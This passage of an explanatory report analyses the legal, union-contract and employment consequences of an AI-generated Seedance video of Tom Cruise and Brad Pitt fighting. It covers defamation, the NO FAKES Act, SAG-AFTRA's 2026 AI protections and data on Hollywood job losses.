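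To win a defamation case, Cruise would have to show that the video made a false factual claim about him that damaged his reputation. As a public figure, he would also need clear and convincing evidence of "actual malice", meaning that Robinson knew the claim was false or seriously doubted its truth. Robinson knew that the conversation had never happened, so the case would depend on whether a reasonable viewer would take the video as a claim about real events.

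Most would not, since the confession in Robinson's video comes in the middle of a film-style fight. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a similarly absurd parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell supposedly described having sex with his mother. The court accepted that readers could not reasonably have understood the advertisement as fact.

Cruise could counter that the voices sound real and that the caption doesn't identify the video as AI-generated. He could add that many Americans believe someone murdered Epstein, and that a clip of just the confession, shared without Robinson's name, could mislead some of them. But the person who made that clip might then be a better defendant than Robinson.

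Pitt's complaint would be different, because the video portrays him as an admirer of a sex offender. Calling someone a good man is an opinion, but an invented quotation can still be defamatory if readers or viewers believe the person said it. The Supreme Court made this point in *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), a case about quotations in a magazine profile. The Court also recognised that people understand some quotations to be invented, and they would normally understand a line from an AI fight scene that way.

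False light, a related privacy claim, applies when someone publicly portrays a person in a false and highly offensive way, even if the portrayal does not damage their reputation. California recognises it, but New York and Florida do not. De Havilland also made this claim, partly because the television drama had her character call her sister a "bitch". She lost, and the judges noted that viewers expect such dramas to invent dialogue.

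Seedance may have written the dialogue, since the Times describes Robinson typing only two lines. He would still be responsible for choosing to publish it. ByteDance would be hard to sue for defamation because it did not know about this particular video. Section 230 protects X.

### What the NO FAKES Act would change

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reported that the bill was reintroduced in Congress on 20 May 2026. According to Manatt, this was its fourth appearance in about three years.

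The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The vote was unanimous, and S&P Global (2026) described a coalition of supporters from Hollywood, the record industry and large technology companies. But on 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor, Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the bill's main Republican sponsor, had long disagreed about how to regulate AI.

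The sponsors' revised text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The definition includes silent videos in which the person did not appear, so it covers both of Robinson's main videos. The text does not require the use to be commercial.

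**Robinson** would be liable for showing the replicas to the public if he knew the actors had not authorised them. The minimum award against an individual is $5,000 per work. If a court counted each actor separately, the main clip and the Epstein version would together cost him at least $20,000. He would also have to pay the actors' legal fees, which could easily exceed that amount. Labelling the videos as AI-generated would not be a defence.

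His strongest argument would be the exclusion for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". There is a good case that the Epstein version is satire. The main clip is harder to classify, for the same reasons that its parody defence is weak.

**X** would be liable only if it failed to act after a valid complaint or deliberately avoided receiving one. It would have to remove the video as soon as feasible and block later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. X could choose the fingerprinting technique, but a simple cryptographic fingerprint would miss many copies because cropping or recompressing a video changes the code completely.

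ByteDance would probably not be liable for the clip under the bill. The bill covers tools that companies design or market mainly to copy specifically identified people, and it explicitly protects makers of other products from liability for what users publish. It would therefore do little to address concerns about general-purpose video models. ByteDance could still be liable if it published an unauthorised replica itself, for instance in a demonstration.

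The bill also partly addresses Pitt's worry about ownership. Living people could not sell the right outright, and a licence could last no more than ten years unless a union contract on digital replicas governed it. The licence would have to describe the intended uses in reasonable detail.

The bill would not apply to Robinson's original post, because it covers only conduct after its enactment and would take effect 180 days after that. If the video was still online then, the actors might argue that continuing to show it was new conduct.

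### New state laws and European measures

Other recent American laws mostly do not cover the clip. Since January 2025, California has required consent for digital replicas of dead performers in films and other expressive works, with minimum damages of $10,000. It has no equivalent rule for living performers, so Robinson might have faced more legal risk if both actors had been dead. Illinois extended its publicity law to digital replicas at the same time. In December 2025, New York passed a rule requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but it concerns invented people whom viewers would not recognize as a real performer.

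The NO FAKES Act would preserve state claims that already existed on 2 January 2025, including those under the ELVIS Act and California's older rules, but it would override many later state laws on replicas in expressive works.

Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025. It would require consent before anyone shared a realistic digital imitation of another person's face, body or voice, and would last for 50 years after the person's death. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt. The law would apply only in Denmark, and the government originally planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026, about seven weeks after Robinson's post.

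Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for obviously artistic or satirical work, but it does not require the consent of the person shown. Robinson named Seedance in his main caption, which would probably have met the disclosure requirement. French criminal law bans unauthorised deepfakes unless they are obviously artificial or clearly labelled.

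| Law | In force when Robinson posted? | Robinson | X | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California publicity law | Yes | Arguable claim, but free expression would probably defeat it | Unlikely | Unlikely unless it used the actors to promote Seedance |
| New York publicity law | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible but untested |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes | Covered, subject to free expression | Possible with knowledge, but Section 230 may block the claim | Probably not |
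| NO FAKES Act | No | Covered unless it counts as satire or commentary | Only after ignoring or avoiding a complaint | Probably not |
| Danish proposal | No | Covered in Denmark unless it counts as satire or parody | Might have to remove the video there | Probably not |

### Consent, satire and fan work

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that represents artists' interests in AI policy, objected to Seedance in a statement on 13 February. It argued that unauthorised deepfakes and voice clones of actors "violate the most basic aspects of personal autonomy", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. On this view, Robinson wronged Cruise and Pitt even if he made no money and deceived no one, because he decided what their faces and bodies would do.

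Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, similarly told The New York Times that a video could violate someone's right to control their image and voice even without malicious intent. The union's contracts require performers' consent for digital replicas, but Robinson did not make his video under one.

Defenders of satire and fan work reply that a general consent requirement would let famous people decide who may criticize them. Cartoonists and impressionists have never needed permission, and politicians would rarely give it for an unflattering joke. Fans could also be sued over harmless tributes, and few could afford to defend themselves in court.

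The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act for encouraging platforms to remove lawful speech. A website risks heavy damages if it keeps an unlawful replica but loses almost nothing by deleting a parody. The 2026 bill lets users contest a removal with a counter-notice, which Holland & Knight (2026) compare to the one in US copyright law. But the user must sign it before a notary, give a home or business address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Many people who make jokes anonymously would give up. Even if a user met these requirements, the bill doesn't clearly require the platform to restore the video.

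Supporters of the bill accept that it needs limits. The RIAA, the record companies' trade body, quotes a recommendation for "clear exceptions" covering parody, satire and news reporting. The bill's definition of a replica also leaves room for satire, because it covers only "highly realistic" likenesses. Someone could portray Tom Cruise with an actor in a wig, a drawing or a crude animation without needing his consent.

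The autonomy argument is much stronger for the Epstein version than for the silent fight. Making a man appear to confess to murder in his own voice interferes with his ability to speak for himself, while showing two action stars in a pretend fight harms their autonomy much less. But the Epstein version is also more obviously satire, so the exceptions in most of these laws would protect it better.

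## What the actors' union said and what it won in its 2026 contract

SAG-AFTRA's contracts generally require a studio to get actors' consent before it puts AI copies of them in a film. ByteDance and Robinson never signed those contracts, so the rules didn't apply to the Cruise–Pitt clip. The union had just begun negotiating a new contract with the studios when Robinson posted the clip. Members ratified the new contract on 4 June 2026. It gives actors more control over their digital replicas and restricts the casting of wholly artificial performers. The union did not get a "Tilly tax", a fee meant to make such performers as expensive as human ones.

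### The union's statement

SAG-AFTRA sided with the studios in a statement of 13 February, which TechRadar published. It argued that the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood" and accused ByteDance of ignoring "basic principles of consent". Unlike several of the studios in their letters, the union made no specific demand and did not threaten to sue.

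The union's president, the actor Sean Astin, had a personal reason to object, because a Seedance video on X showed him as Samwise Gamgee, his character in *The Lord of the Rings*, delivering a line he had never spoken, according to *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”*. Unlike the Cruise–Pitt clip, that video copied a studio's character as well as an actor's face, which gave the union and the studios a shared grievance. In January, Astin had told TechRadar that realistic AI tools open to the public could pose "an existential threat to our organization".

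Crabtree-Ireland told The New York Times that material like the clip "could not be produced by any of the signatories to our contracts" without the actors' "specific, informed consent". This is broadly right, though the contract has exceptions that a studio's lawyers could try to use.

### How the 2023 rules work

The rules date from November 2023, when the union and the studios ended a 118-day strike in which AI was a major issue. An actor's rights depend on which kind of artificial performer the studio uses, as defined in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the text of that agreement:

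| Kind | Meaning | What the studio needs |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based digital replica | A copy of a performer's voice or likeness that the studio makes while employing that performer | The performer's consent |
| Independently created digital replica | A recognisable copy of a performer, playing a character in a film for which the studio did not hire that performer | The performer's consent |
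| Background actor digital replica | A copy of an extra, made with the extra's participation | The extra's consent |
| Synthetic performer | A realistic artificial person who resembles no identifiable performer and has no human voice | Notice to the union and bargaining over payment, if any |

Suppose a studio hires an actor for an action film and wants a replica for some of the fights. It has to take these steps:

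1. It gives the actor at least 48 hours' notice before a scan. If it hires the actor later than that, it gives notice at the time of hiring.
2. It gets the actor's consent to the scan in a conspicuous passage that the actor signs or initials separately.
3. It pays for the time. A scan during a normal working day counts as work, and a scan on a separate day usually earns a full day's pay.
4. It gets consent to use the replica in new material, based on a "reasonably specific description" of that use.
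5. It estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person, and pays for them at the actor's daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher.

If the actor earns $2,000 a day and the replica replaces three days of work, the studio owes $6,000. It may also owe residuals, the further payments performers receive when a film reaches television, streaming or other later markets.

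To use the same replica in another film, the studio must get the actor's consent again and negotiate separately. It normally can't ask for this consent when it first hires the actor, because people who need a job may agree to almost anything. The main exception is a planned series such as a trilogy, if the studio identifies each film and describes the use. The studio owns the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), but can't use it without the actor's permission.

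The contract also has exceptions. Studios don't need consent for routine post-production, or for changes that leave a scene "substantially as scripped, performed and/or recorded". The rules on using replicas exclude digital effects for stunts that would seriously endanger a person, and for scenes in which nobody could recognise the performer. This gives studios quite a lot of freedom in action films. Performers on Schedule F, the terms for people who earn a large flat fee per film, get no automatic extra payment for a replica, so stars like Cruise and Pitt would have to rely on what their agents had negotiated.

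### Could a studio have made the clip without permission?

If a studio had put the fight in a film without hiring either actor, the digital versions of them would normally have counted as independently created replicas. The studio would have needed written consent from both men before releasing the film. It would also have had to negotiate a fee with each of them and make pension and health contributions on those fees.

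A studio could have made two arguments against this. First, the definition covers only replicas that play a character, not those that appear as the real performer. Robinson's fighters have no names or costumes that suggest they are anyone else, so a studio might have argued that they were simply Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Second, the contract waives consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire and parody, so a studio could have relied on much the same free-expression defence as Robinson. Crabtree-Ireland's "could not" was too strong for a short satirical clip, but more defensible for an ordinary action film with the two actors in leading roles.

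The union would have taken such a dispute to an arbitrator, who could award money but could not order the studio to withdraw the film.

Under another rule, a producer who prompts an AI system for a new face with one actor's eyes and another's mouth must get consent from both actors. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, says the rule applies when a producer uses a performer's "name or facial feature". The contract is narrower and requires a "name and facial feature" in the prompt. The difference could matter for a model like Seedance, because a producer could upload a photograph of someone's eyes without typing a name.

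### Why the contract did not bind ByteDance or Robinson

SAG-AFTRA made the agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which signed on behalf of a list of producers, according to the opening of the Production Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Theatrical and Television Agreement*. The AMPTP negotiates labour contracts for the studios and streaming services. It is separate from the MPA, which led the campaign against ByteDance, though many companies belong to both.

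Neither ByteDance nor Robinson was a party to the union's contract, so the union couldn't take either of them to arbitration. It also had little bargaining power over ByteDance, because a strike works by withholding labour, and Seedance had produced convincing copies of two members without any work from them.

The contract applies to a studio's use of tools like Seedance. If Disney used Seedance to put a recognisable actor in a film, it would need that actor's consent regardless of who built the model. The union has to rely on likeness law against everyone else. It told members in its 2024 bulletin that the right of publicity would help against misuse by third parties, and that it was pursuing further legislation.

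### What the union wanted in 2026

The union kept its full list of proposals secret. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, quoted a notice that the proposals "are confidential and are not released", and complained that this hid them only from members, since the studios would see them anyway. The union's general aims were public. Fortune (2026) reported that Crabtree-Ireland wanted to limit both digital replicas of real actors and synthetic performers.

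The best-known idea was the Tilly tax, named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. Eline van der Velden, an actor and technologist, created Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes a version of the tax in which a production using a synthetic performer would pay a union fund what it would have paid a member for the role. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," Crabtree-Ireland told a union conference in Washington in March.

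Suppose a human actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic one $5,000. A fee equal to the actor's pay would raise the synthetic performer's cost to $55,000, so the producer would save nothing by replacing the human.

SAG-AFTRA already had a precedent in its 2025 contract for commercials, which it said would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". That contract also requires consent before anyone trains AI on performers' data, and sets a fee of one and a half times the normal session rate when an advertiser uses a digital replica to generate a performance.

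The studios rejected the tax for film and television. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a "nonstarter" because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios have long avoided contract terms for technology they don't yet use, and this reluctance contributed to the breakdown over AI in 2023. Waiting is risky for the union because once a practice is common, producers' budgets and schedules depend on it.

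### What the studios agreed to

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 2 May, for a contract running from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives most of the AI terms:

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Uncertain, because the definition required "physical participation" | Same protection as a scanned replica |
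| Replica of an actor the studio has not hired for the film | Consent and a negotiated fee, with no minimum | Consent, at least the minimum rate for a day performer, and residuals where a human would receive them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
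| Storage | No specific rule | Restricted access and reasonable protection against theft or copying |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Notice, bargaining and proof of "significant additional value" |
| Licensing performances to train AI | Regular meetings about possible payment | Notice of certain paid licences, and a meeting if the union asks |

The rule on replicas made without scans is a response to advances in AI. In 2023 the negotiators were thinking mainly of actors being scanned by a ring of cameras. A studio can now build a replica from ordinary footage of a performance, much as a Seedance user can upload a reference video, and the actor might not know.

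The new contract also narrows the exception for scenes that remain as "scripted". The word now refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene, so a producer can no longer write a new version afterwards and argue that the altered performance follows the script.

Other gains are weaker. Producers now need an "articulable business reason" before asking to scan someone, but they don't have to disclose it automatically. They must tell the union about a licence for AI training only when an unaffiliated company pays for performances to train a commercial system open to the public. This rule gives actors no right to refuse and no guaranteed share of the money, so it is much weaker than the advertising contract's consent requirement. It also doesn't cover training without a licence, which is what the studios accused ByteDance of.

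### The limits on synthetic performers

The studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also agreed that they don't intend to cast a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, the union can ask why the producer can't use a replica of a member, who would have to consent and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland thought this would rule out many of the usual reasons for using a synthetic performer, because replicas have very similar capabilities.

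The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so arbitrators will have to decide what it means. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than a human performer's pay. In the earlier example, the synthetic performer saves the producer $45,000. If the producer sees a 30% chance of losing in arbitration, the damages would have to exceed $45,000 ÷ 0.3 = $150,000 for the expected cost to outweigh the savings. Damages equal to the actor's $50,000 pay would have an expected cost of only $15,000, which is too low to deter the producer.

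The procedure may also discourage producers. Crabtree-Ireland expected it to take about a month, which is awkward for a production that has already booked its crew and soundstage. He argued that the uncertainty was "itself a deterrent". That is plausible while synthetic performers are rare, but an early ruling in favour of a studio could remove much of the uncertainty. The cost of the Tilly tax would have been more predictable because it wouldn't have depended on an arbitrator's opinion.

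These limits apply only to synthetic performers, which can't be recognisable as real ones. They would cover a fight between two invented men, but not the Cruise–Pitt clip, even if a studio had made it.

### The vote and later agreements

SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 91.42% to 8.58% on a turnout of 19.25%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026). In 2023, the union reported 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for the 2026 contract, compared with about 30% for the previous one. The share who voted against also fell, from about 8% to under 2%. Members were probably less worried this time, or at least less interested, since the 2023 vote came after months without work.

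Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, called the talks "drama-free". The studios wanted a four-year term instead of the usual three for stability. The union agreed only after the studios had made the extra year worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The longer term keeps most of the contract's AI rules in place until the middle of 2030, which is a drawback because the technology is changing quickly. Seedance went from silent clips to 30-second scenes with sound in about a year.

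The terms soon influenced other negotiations. The British actors' union, Equity, responded that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections" (Wiggin, *AI and the Creative Industries*, 2026). In October, SAG-AFTRA agreed to new television animation contracts that also expanded its AI protections (Lang, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, 2026). Members ratified them at the end of the month (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

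### How the writers' terms compare

The Writers Guild of America also went on strike in 2023, and won rules that protect writers' credits and pay. A studio can't count AI-generated text as source material to reduce a writer's credit or fee. It can't require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. Writers can use AI if the studio agrees.

These rules cover who gets credit and money for a script, whereas the actors' rules are mostly about consent to the use of a face or voice. Neither set applies to someone who types a prompt at home. The guild's members ratified a new four-year contract on 24 April 2026, three days before the actors' talks resumed.

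### Did the clip affect the negotiations?

No negotiator on either side is known to have cited the clip during the talks. The timing also suggests that the clip did not lead to the union's main demands. Negotiations opened on 9 February, two days before Robinson's post, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The Tilly tax was already public by then, as theGeek's *The “Tilly Tax” Is SAG-AFTRA’s Next Move Against AI Actors* shows. The union had collected its proposals at meetings with members in 2025, and both sides had promised in the 2023 contract to start discussing generative AI six months before that contract expired.

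When the deal went to members, Astin and Crabtree-Ireland did not mention Seedance in their statements in Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA National Board "Decisively" Approves Tentative Agreement* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the clip had no influence, because the bargaining took place in private. Crabtree-Ireland knew about the clip, since he discussed it with The New York Times during the first week or so of talks.

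The clip may still have made the negotiations friendlier. The union publicly sided with the studios against ByteDance on the fifth day of talks, while it was bargaining with the studios over their own use of AI. Both sides wanted AI companies to ask permission before copying films or performers, but they disagreed about what studios should owe performers when studios used AI themselves. A studio that had just demanded consent for the use of Spider-Man would have found it awkward to argue that an actor's consent was unimportant.

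Crabtree-Ireland said the studios "came to the table with a different perspective" from 2023, according to France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), but he does not appear to have linked this to Seedance. The studios also had good reason to want a quiet negotiation after the costly strikes of 2023. The clip could have made them less willing to compromise, because it suggested AI might save them more money than they had thought. It doesn't seem to have changed their position on the Tilly tax. In May, after three months of alarm about Seedance, the studio sources who spoke to TheWrap still described synthetic performers as a hypothetical problem.

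## Rhett Reese's warning and the evidence on film jobs

Rhett Reese's forecast that one person would soon be able to make a Hollywood-quality film had not come true by late 2026. American film employment has fallen sharply since 2022, but most of the loss came before AI could generate convincing video. Lower studio spending and work moving out of California explain the loss better than AI does. So far, AI has most clearly affected particular tasks in editing and visual effects, which puts the junior jobs built around those tasks at risk.

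### What Reese predicted

Reese shared the Cruise–Pitt clip on 11 February, writing, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." When another user replied that the video looked bad, he answered that one person at a computer would very soon be able to make a film "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". The film would "suck" if that person had no talent, he wrote, but someone with the talent and taste of the director Christopher Nolan would soon come along and make a "tremendous" one. In another post, quoted by The Express Tribune, he added that Hollywood had long kept young and poor people out of filmmaking, and that they would use tools like Seedance to get noticed.

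To avoid sounding enthusiastic, Reese then clarified that he was "terrified", because he and people he loved could lose their careers. The clip scared him because it looked so professional. He wrote that anyone who honestly thought it was slop had nothing to worry about. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* quotes the post at length.

"I could just see it costing jobs all over the place," Reese told The New York Times a few days later. He expected studios to use AI to save money, and pointed out that an AI screenplay would cost less than one of his. He said he would make AI disappear from creative work if he could. He doesn't appear to have publicly revised his forecast since.

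In his posts, Reese described talented outsiders using cheap tools to compete with the studios, but in the interview he described the studios themselves using AI to cut costs. Jobs could disappear much sooner in the second case, because a studio can save money by automating a single task, while an outsider has to make an entire film to compete.

### How close a one-person film was by late 2026

For the forecast to come true, one person would need convincing shots, characters who stay consistent for two hours, a good script, an audience and the legal right to release the film.

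Video models have made the most progress on individual shots, especially action, while acting is harder for them. TechRadar's *I've been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don't have to* criticized plasticky skin, characters who never blinked, and emotions that were missing or came out as odd tics, such as a man who seemed to sniff his pen in panic. These were early examples, but they show why a fight without dialogue was a flattering demonstration.

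Keeping characters consistent is mostly a problem of labour. A two-hour film needs 240 clips of 30 seconds, the longest Seedance 2.5 can generate. Suppose each of the 239 joins between clips has a 99% chance of showing no visible change in a face, a costume or the light. The chance that all of them work is 0.99²³⁹, or about 9%. The film is still possible, but someone has to find the bad joins and redo them.

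The computing is cheap by comparison. Seedance 2.0 is listed at $0.30 per second, so generating two hours of video would cost $2,160, or $21,600 with ten attempts at every second. Feature-length AI films already exist, but none appears to have passed for an ordinary Hollywood release.

Reese imagined a talented person in charge, so the forecast in his posts could come true even if AI can't write a good script, but his fear for his own job depends on AI being able to write one. He was right that a language model can draft a screenplay for almost nothing, but a studio saves much less if it then has to pay a writer to fix the draft. No major studio appears to have released a film whose script came mainly from AI. The Writers Guild's rules on credits and fees don't stop studios from ordering fewer scripts from people.

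The evidence on whether audiences will accept AI in films is mixed. Duke University cites a YouGov poll in which people were far less willing to accept AI in filmmaking when it generated new characters and footage or replaced actors. But what people tell pollsters may not match what they watch, and Amazon is betting that some viewers will accept AI. In May 2026 it ordered three animated series made with AI, TheWrap reported. Animation is an easier test than live action because viewers don't expect the characters to look like photographed people.

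A feature starring copies of Cruise and Pitt would be very hard to clear legally without their consent, but using invented faces avoids most of that problem. A solo filmmaker also isn't bound by SAG-AFTRA's contract. But US copyright law requires a human author, so a distributor might reasonably ask how much of a largely generated film it could stop others from copying.

### What the sceptics said

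According to Tilly, Simu Liu wrote that "anyone who has ever watched a martial arts movie" would know the fight was "absolutely dogsh*t". He has the experience to judge, but he was criticizing one video from a model that was days old. We can't infer much from it about what a better model, or a better choreographer using the same one, could do.

Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, found nothing moving or even provocative in the Seedance clips of anime, science fiction and superhero battles that had filled her social media feeds. She called such tools "averaging machines" at best, and told The New York Times that the greatest art was never made quickly or impersonally.

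Her phrase has some technical basis. Video models learn common patterns from their training data, and ByteDance's engineers trained at least the first Seedance to produce videos that raters liked, which probably favours familiar results. A person with unusual taste can still work against this tendency by writing specific prompts and rejecting most of the output. Campbell's argument also gives little reassurance to people who make ordinary commercials or background effects, because their employers rarely need great art.

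The A.V. Club objected that Reese's forecast was old. Four years earlier Joe Russo, who co-directed several Marvel films and sat on the boards of several AI companies, had predicted that viewers would one day question an AI Tom Cruise in their living rooms. It added that a new video revived such predictions every few months. Those past failures are a good reason to distrust the phrase "next to no time", but the models have improved a great deal in those four years, which weakens the case for dismissing the forecast altogether.

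Others thought the clip's origin made the alarm unwarranted. After Peterson published his evidence that stunt footage had guided the fight, The A.V. Club declared Hollywood "uncooked". This goes too far, because effects artists and stunt performers would have reason to worry even if Peterson was right. No Film School mentioned a more modest reaction: "Let me know when they can do this at scale." That is a fair test, and no one had met it by late 2026.

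### How many film jobs have disappeared

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) puts recent employment in American film and video production about 100,000 below its October 2022 peak. Duke University reports that production jobs fell more than 35% between that month and February 2026, apparently counting the same group of workers.

A wider measure shows when the losses happened. FRED's *Employment for Information*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, covers the whole film and video industry, including cinemas and self-employed people. It sets employment in 2017 at 100:

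| Year | Employment index |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 89.4 |
| 2022 | 100.0 |
| 2023 | 92.1 |
| 2024 | 85.3 |
| 2025 | 84.1 |

The index fell by 15.9 points between 2022 and 2025, with 14.7 of those points lost by 2024. The first Seedance model did not come out until June 2025. Video generators therefore can't have caused most of the decline, although studios might have cut some jobs because of other kinds of AI.

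The losses continued, but more slowly. TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026) reported 337,400 jobs in March 2026, 3.8% fewer than the 350,700 a year earlier. By then, Seedance 2.0 had been available for only a few weeks, mainly in China.

### Filming in Los Angeles

FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits in the Los Angeles area, counts shoot days. A shoot day is one crew's permission to film on location during a 24-hour period. FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* gives the total for 2025. The 2026 figures are from FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026) and *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026), and from a local news report, *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026).

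| Period | Shoot days | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 19,694 | 23,480 | −16.1% |
| January–March 2026 | 5,121 | 5,295 | −3.3% |
| April–June 2026 | 4,711 | 5,394 | −12.7% |
| July–September 2026 | 4,171 | 4,380 | −4.8% |

There were 14,003 shoot days in the first nine months of 2026, 7.1% fewer than in the same months of 2025. So the decline slowed in the year when video models became much better. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) puts the latest quarter nearly 29% below the five-year average, while *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* puts it 38.5% below.

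Money and geography explain many of the changes. California expanded its tax credits, and productions that received them logged 505 shoot days between July and September, up from 242 a year earlier. Television comedy rose from 79 days to 192. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved to Los Angeles from British Columbia, and its showrunner said the tax credit made this possible. A tax credit would be unlikely to bring back so much location filming if studios were mainly replacing it with generated video. *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (Fuster, 2026) attributes the second-quarter decline to the continuing departure of reality television. Fuster also described a fall in production spending internationally, so moves abroad don't fully explain the decline.

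Commercials look most likely to have lost work to AI, because they are short enough for current video models and their shoot days fell 15.9% in the third quarter, from 668 to 562. But commercials don't qualify for California's film tax credits, so producers had more reason to shoot them elsewhere. Filming for online content, which is often just as short, rose 16.3%. AI may be taking some work from commercial crews, but these numbers aren't enough to show that.

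Shoot days are a limited measure of AI's effects. They exclude filming on studio soundstages, and an effects artist could lose a job to software without changing the count.

### Does exposure to AI predict job losses?

*Creative Disruption* (2026), a study from Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, concluded that AI had not caused California's creative economy to shrink. Employment in film, television and sound in the state had fallen by 29.6% since late 2022. Economic consultants Patrick Adler and Taner Osman combined employment records with more than 20 interviews, mostly with people in visual effects, animation, editing and software.

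The researchers used three existing measures of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. If AI were the main cause of job losses, the most exposed occupations should have lost the most jobs. Instead, the most exposed quarter of creative occupations grew faster than the rest of the economy. Writers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers, whom the researchers considered less exposed, lost them.

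Adler and Osman also divided California's losses into three parts, a method called shift-share analysis:

change in jobs = E × g + E × (i − g) + E × (c − i)

E is the number of jobs at the start, g is the growth of all US employment, i is the industry's growth across the US, and c is its growth in California. Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs in California, US employment grows by 3%, and the industry shrinks by 10% nationally but 20% in California. The three parts are +30, −130 and −100 (the loss specific to California), for a total loss of 200 jobs.

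Across the whole creative economy, about 57,000 of the 114,000 lost jobs were due to factors specific to California. Shift-share analysis can't identify AI as a cause, because a technology that destroyed jobs everywhere would lower the industry term, i. So the researchers checked whether California had done worst in the industries most exposed to AI, and found no meaningful relationship.

They blamed high costs in California and the end of "Peak TV", a period when streaming services spent more on new programmes than subscribers' payments could cover. Work had also been moving from Los Angeles County to other parts of the US. The county's share of US film and television jobs fell from 35% to 27% during 2023, according to LAist's report on an earlier Otis study. The actors' and writers' strikes stopped much of Hollywood's work that year, which probably exaggerated the shift.

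The study is good evidence about 2022 to 2025, but less useful for judging Seedance. Its exposure measures date from 2021, 2023 and 2024, before video models could convincingly copy a performance, so it made sense then to treat actors as relatively safe from AI. If actors now count as highly exposed, their job losses are no longer evidence that AI wasn't the cause, although the timing still suggests other causes.

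Otis College's annual update (2026) estimated that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, while the number of support jobs fell. This estimate is partly a statistical forecast and covers every creative industry, so it doesn't show that film artists are doing well. Film, television and sound jobs in Los Angeles County fell by 10% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Otis lists Sony Pictures among its supporters, but the main employment figures come from public records.

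### Savings and layoffs linked to AI

There are few well-documented film layoffs that an employer attributed to AI, but more examples of AI saving time or money. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that AI had helped complete a collapsing-building shot for the Argentine series *The Eternaut* ten times faster than usual methods would have. He said the series couldn't otherwise have afforded the shot, so artists may not have lost any work on it. Doug Liman's film about the creator of Bitcoin is a clearer case of AI replacing work. The A.V. Club reported that it was using AI locations and adjustments to actors instead of reshoots.

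In conventional effects, artists build the objects, and computers simulate their physics. A generative model has already learned roughly how water or smoke looks, so it can skip much of the simulation. Semafor reported that Samira Bakhtiar, an Amazon Web Services executive, thinks this reduces the number of steps in filmmaking. She has an interest in the claim because Amazon sells the computing, but generative models do work this way.

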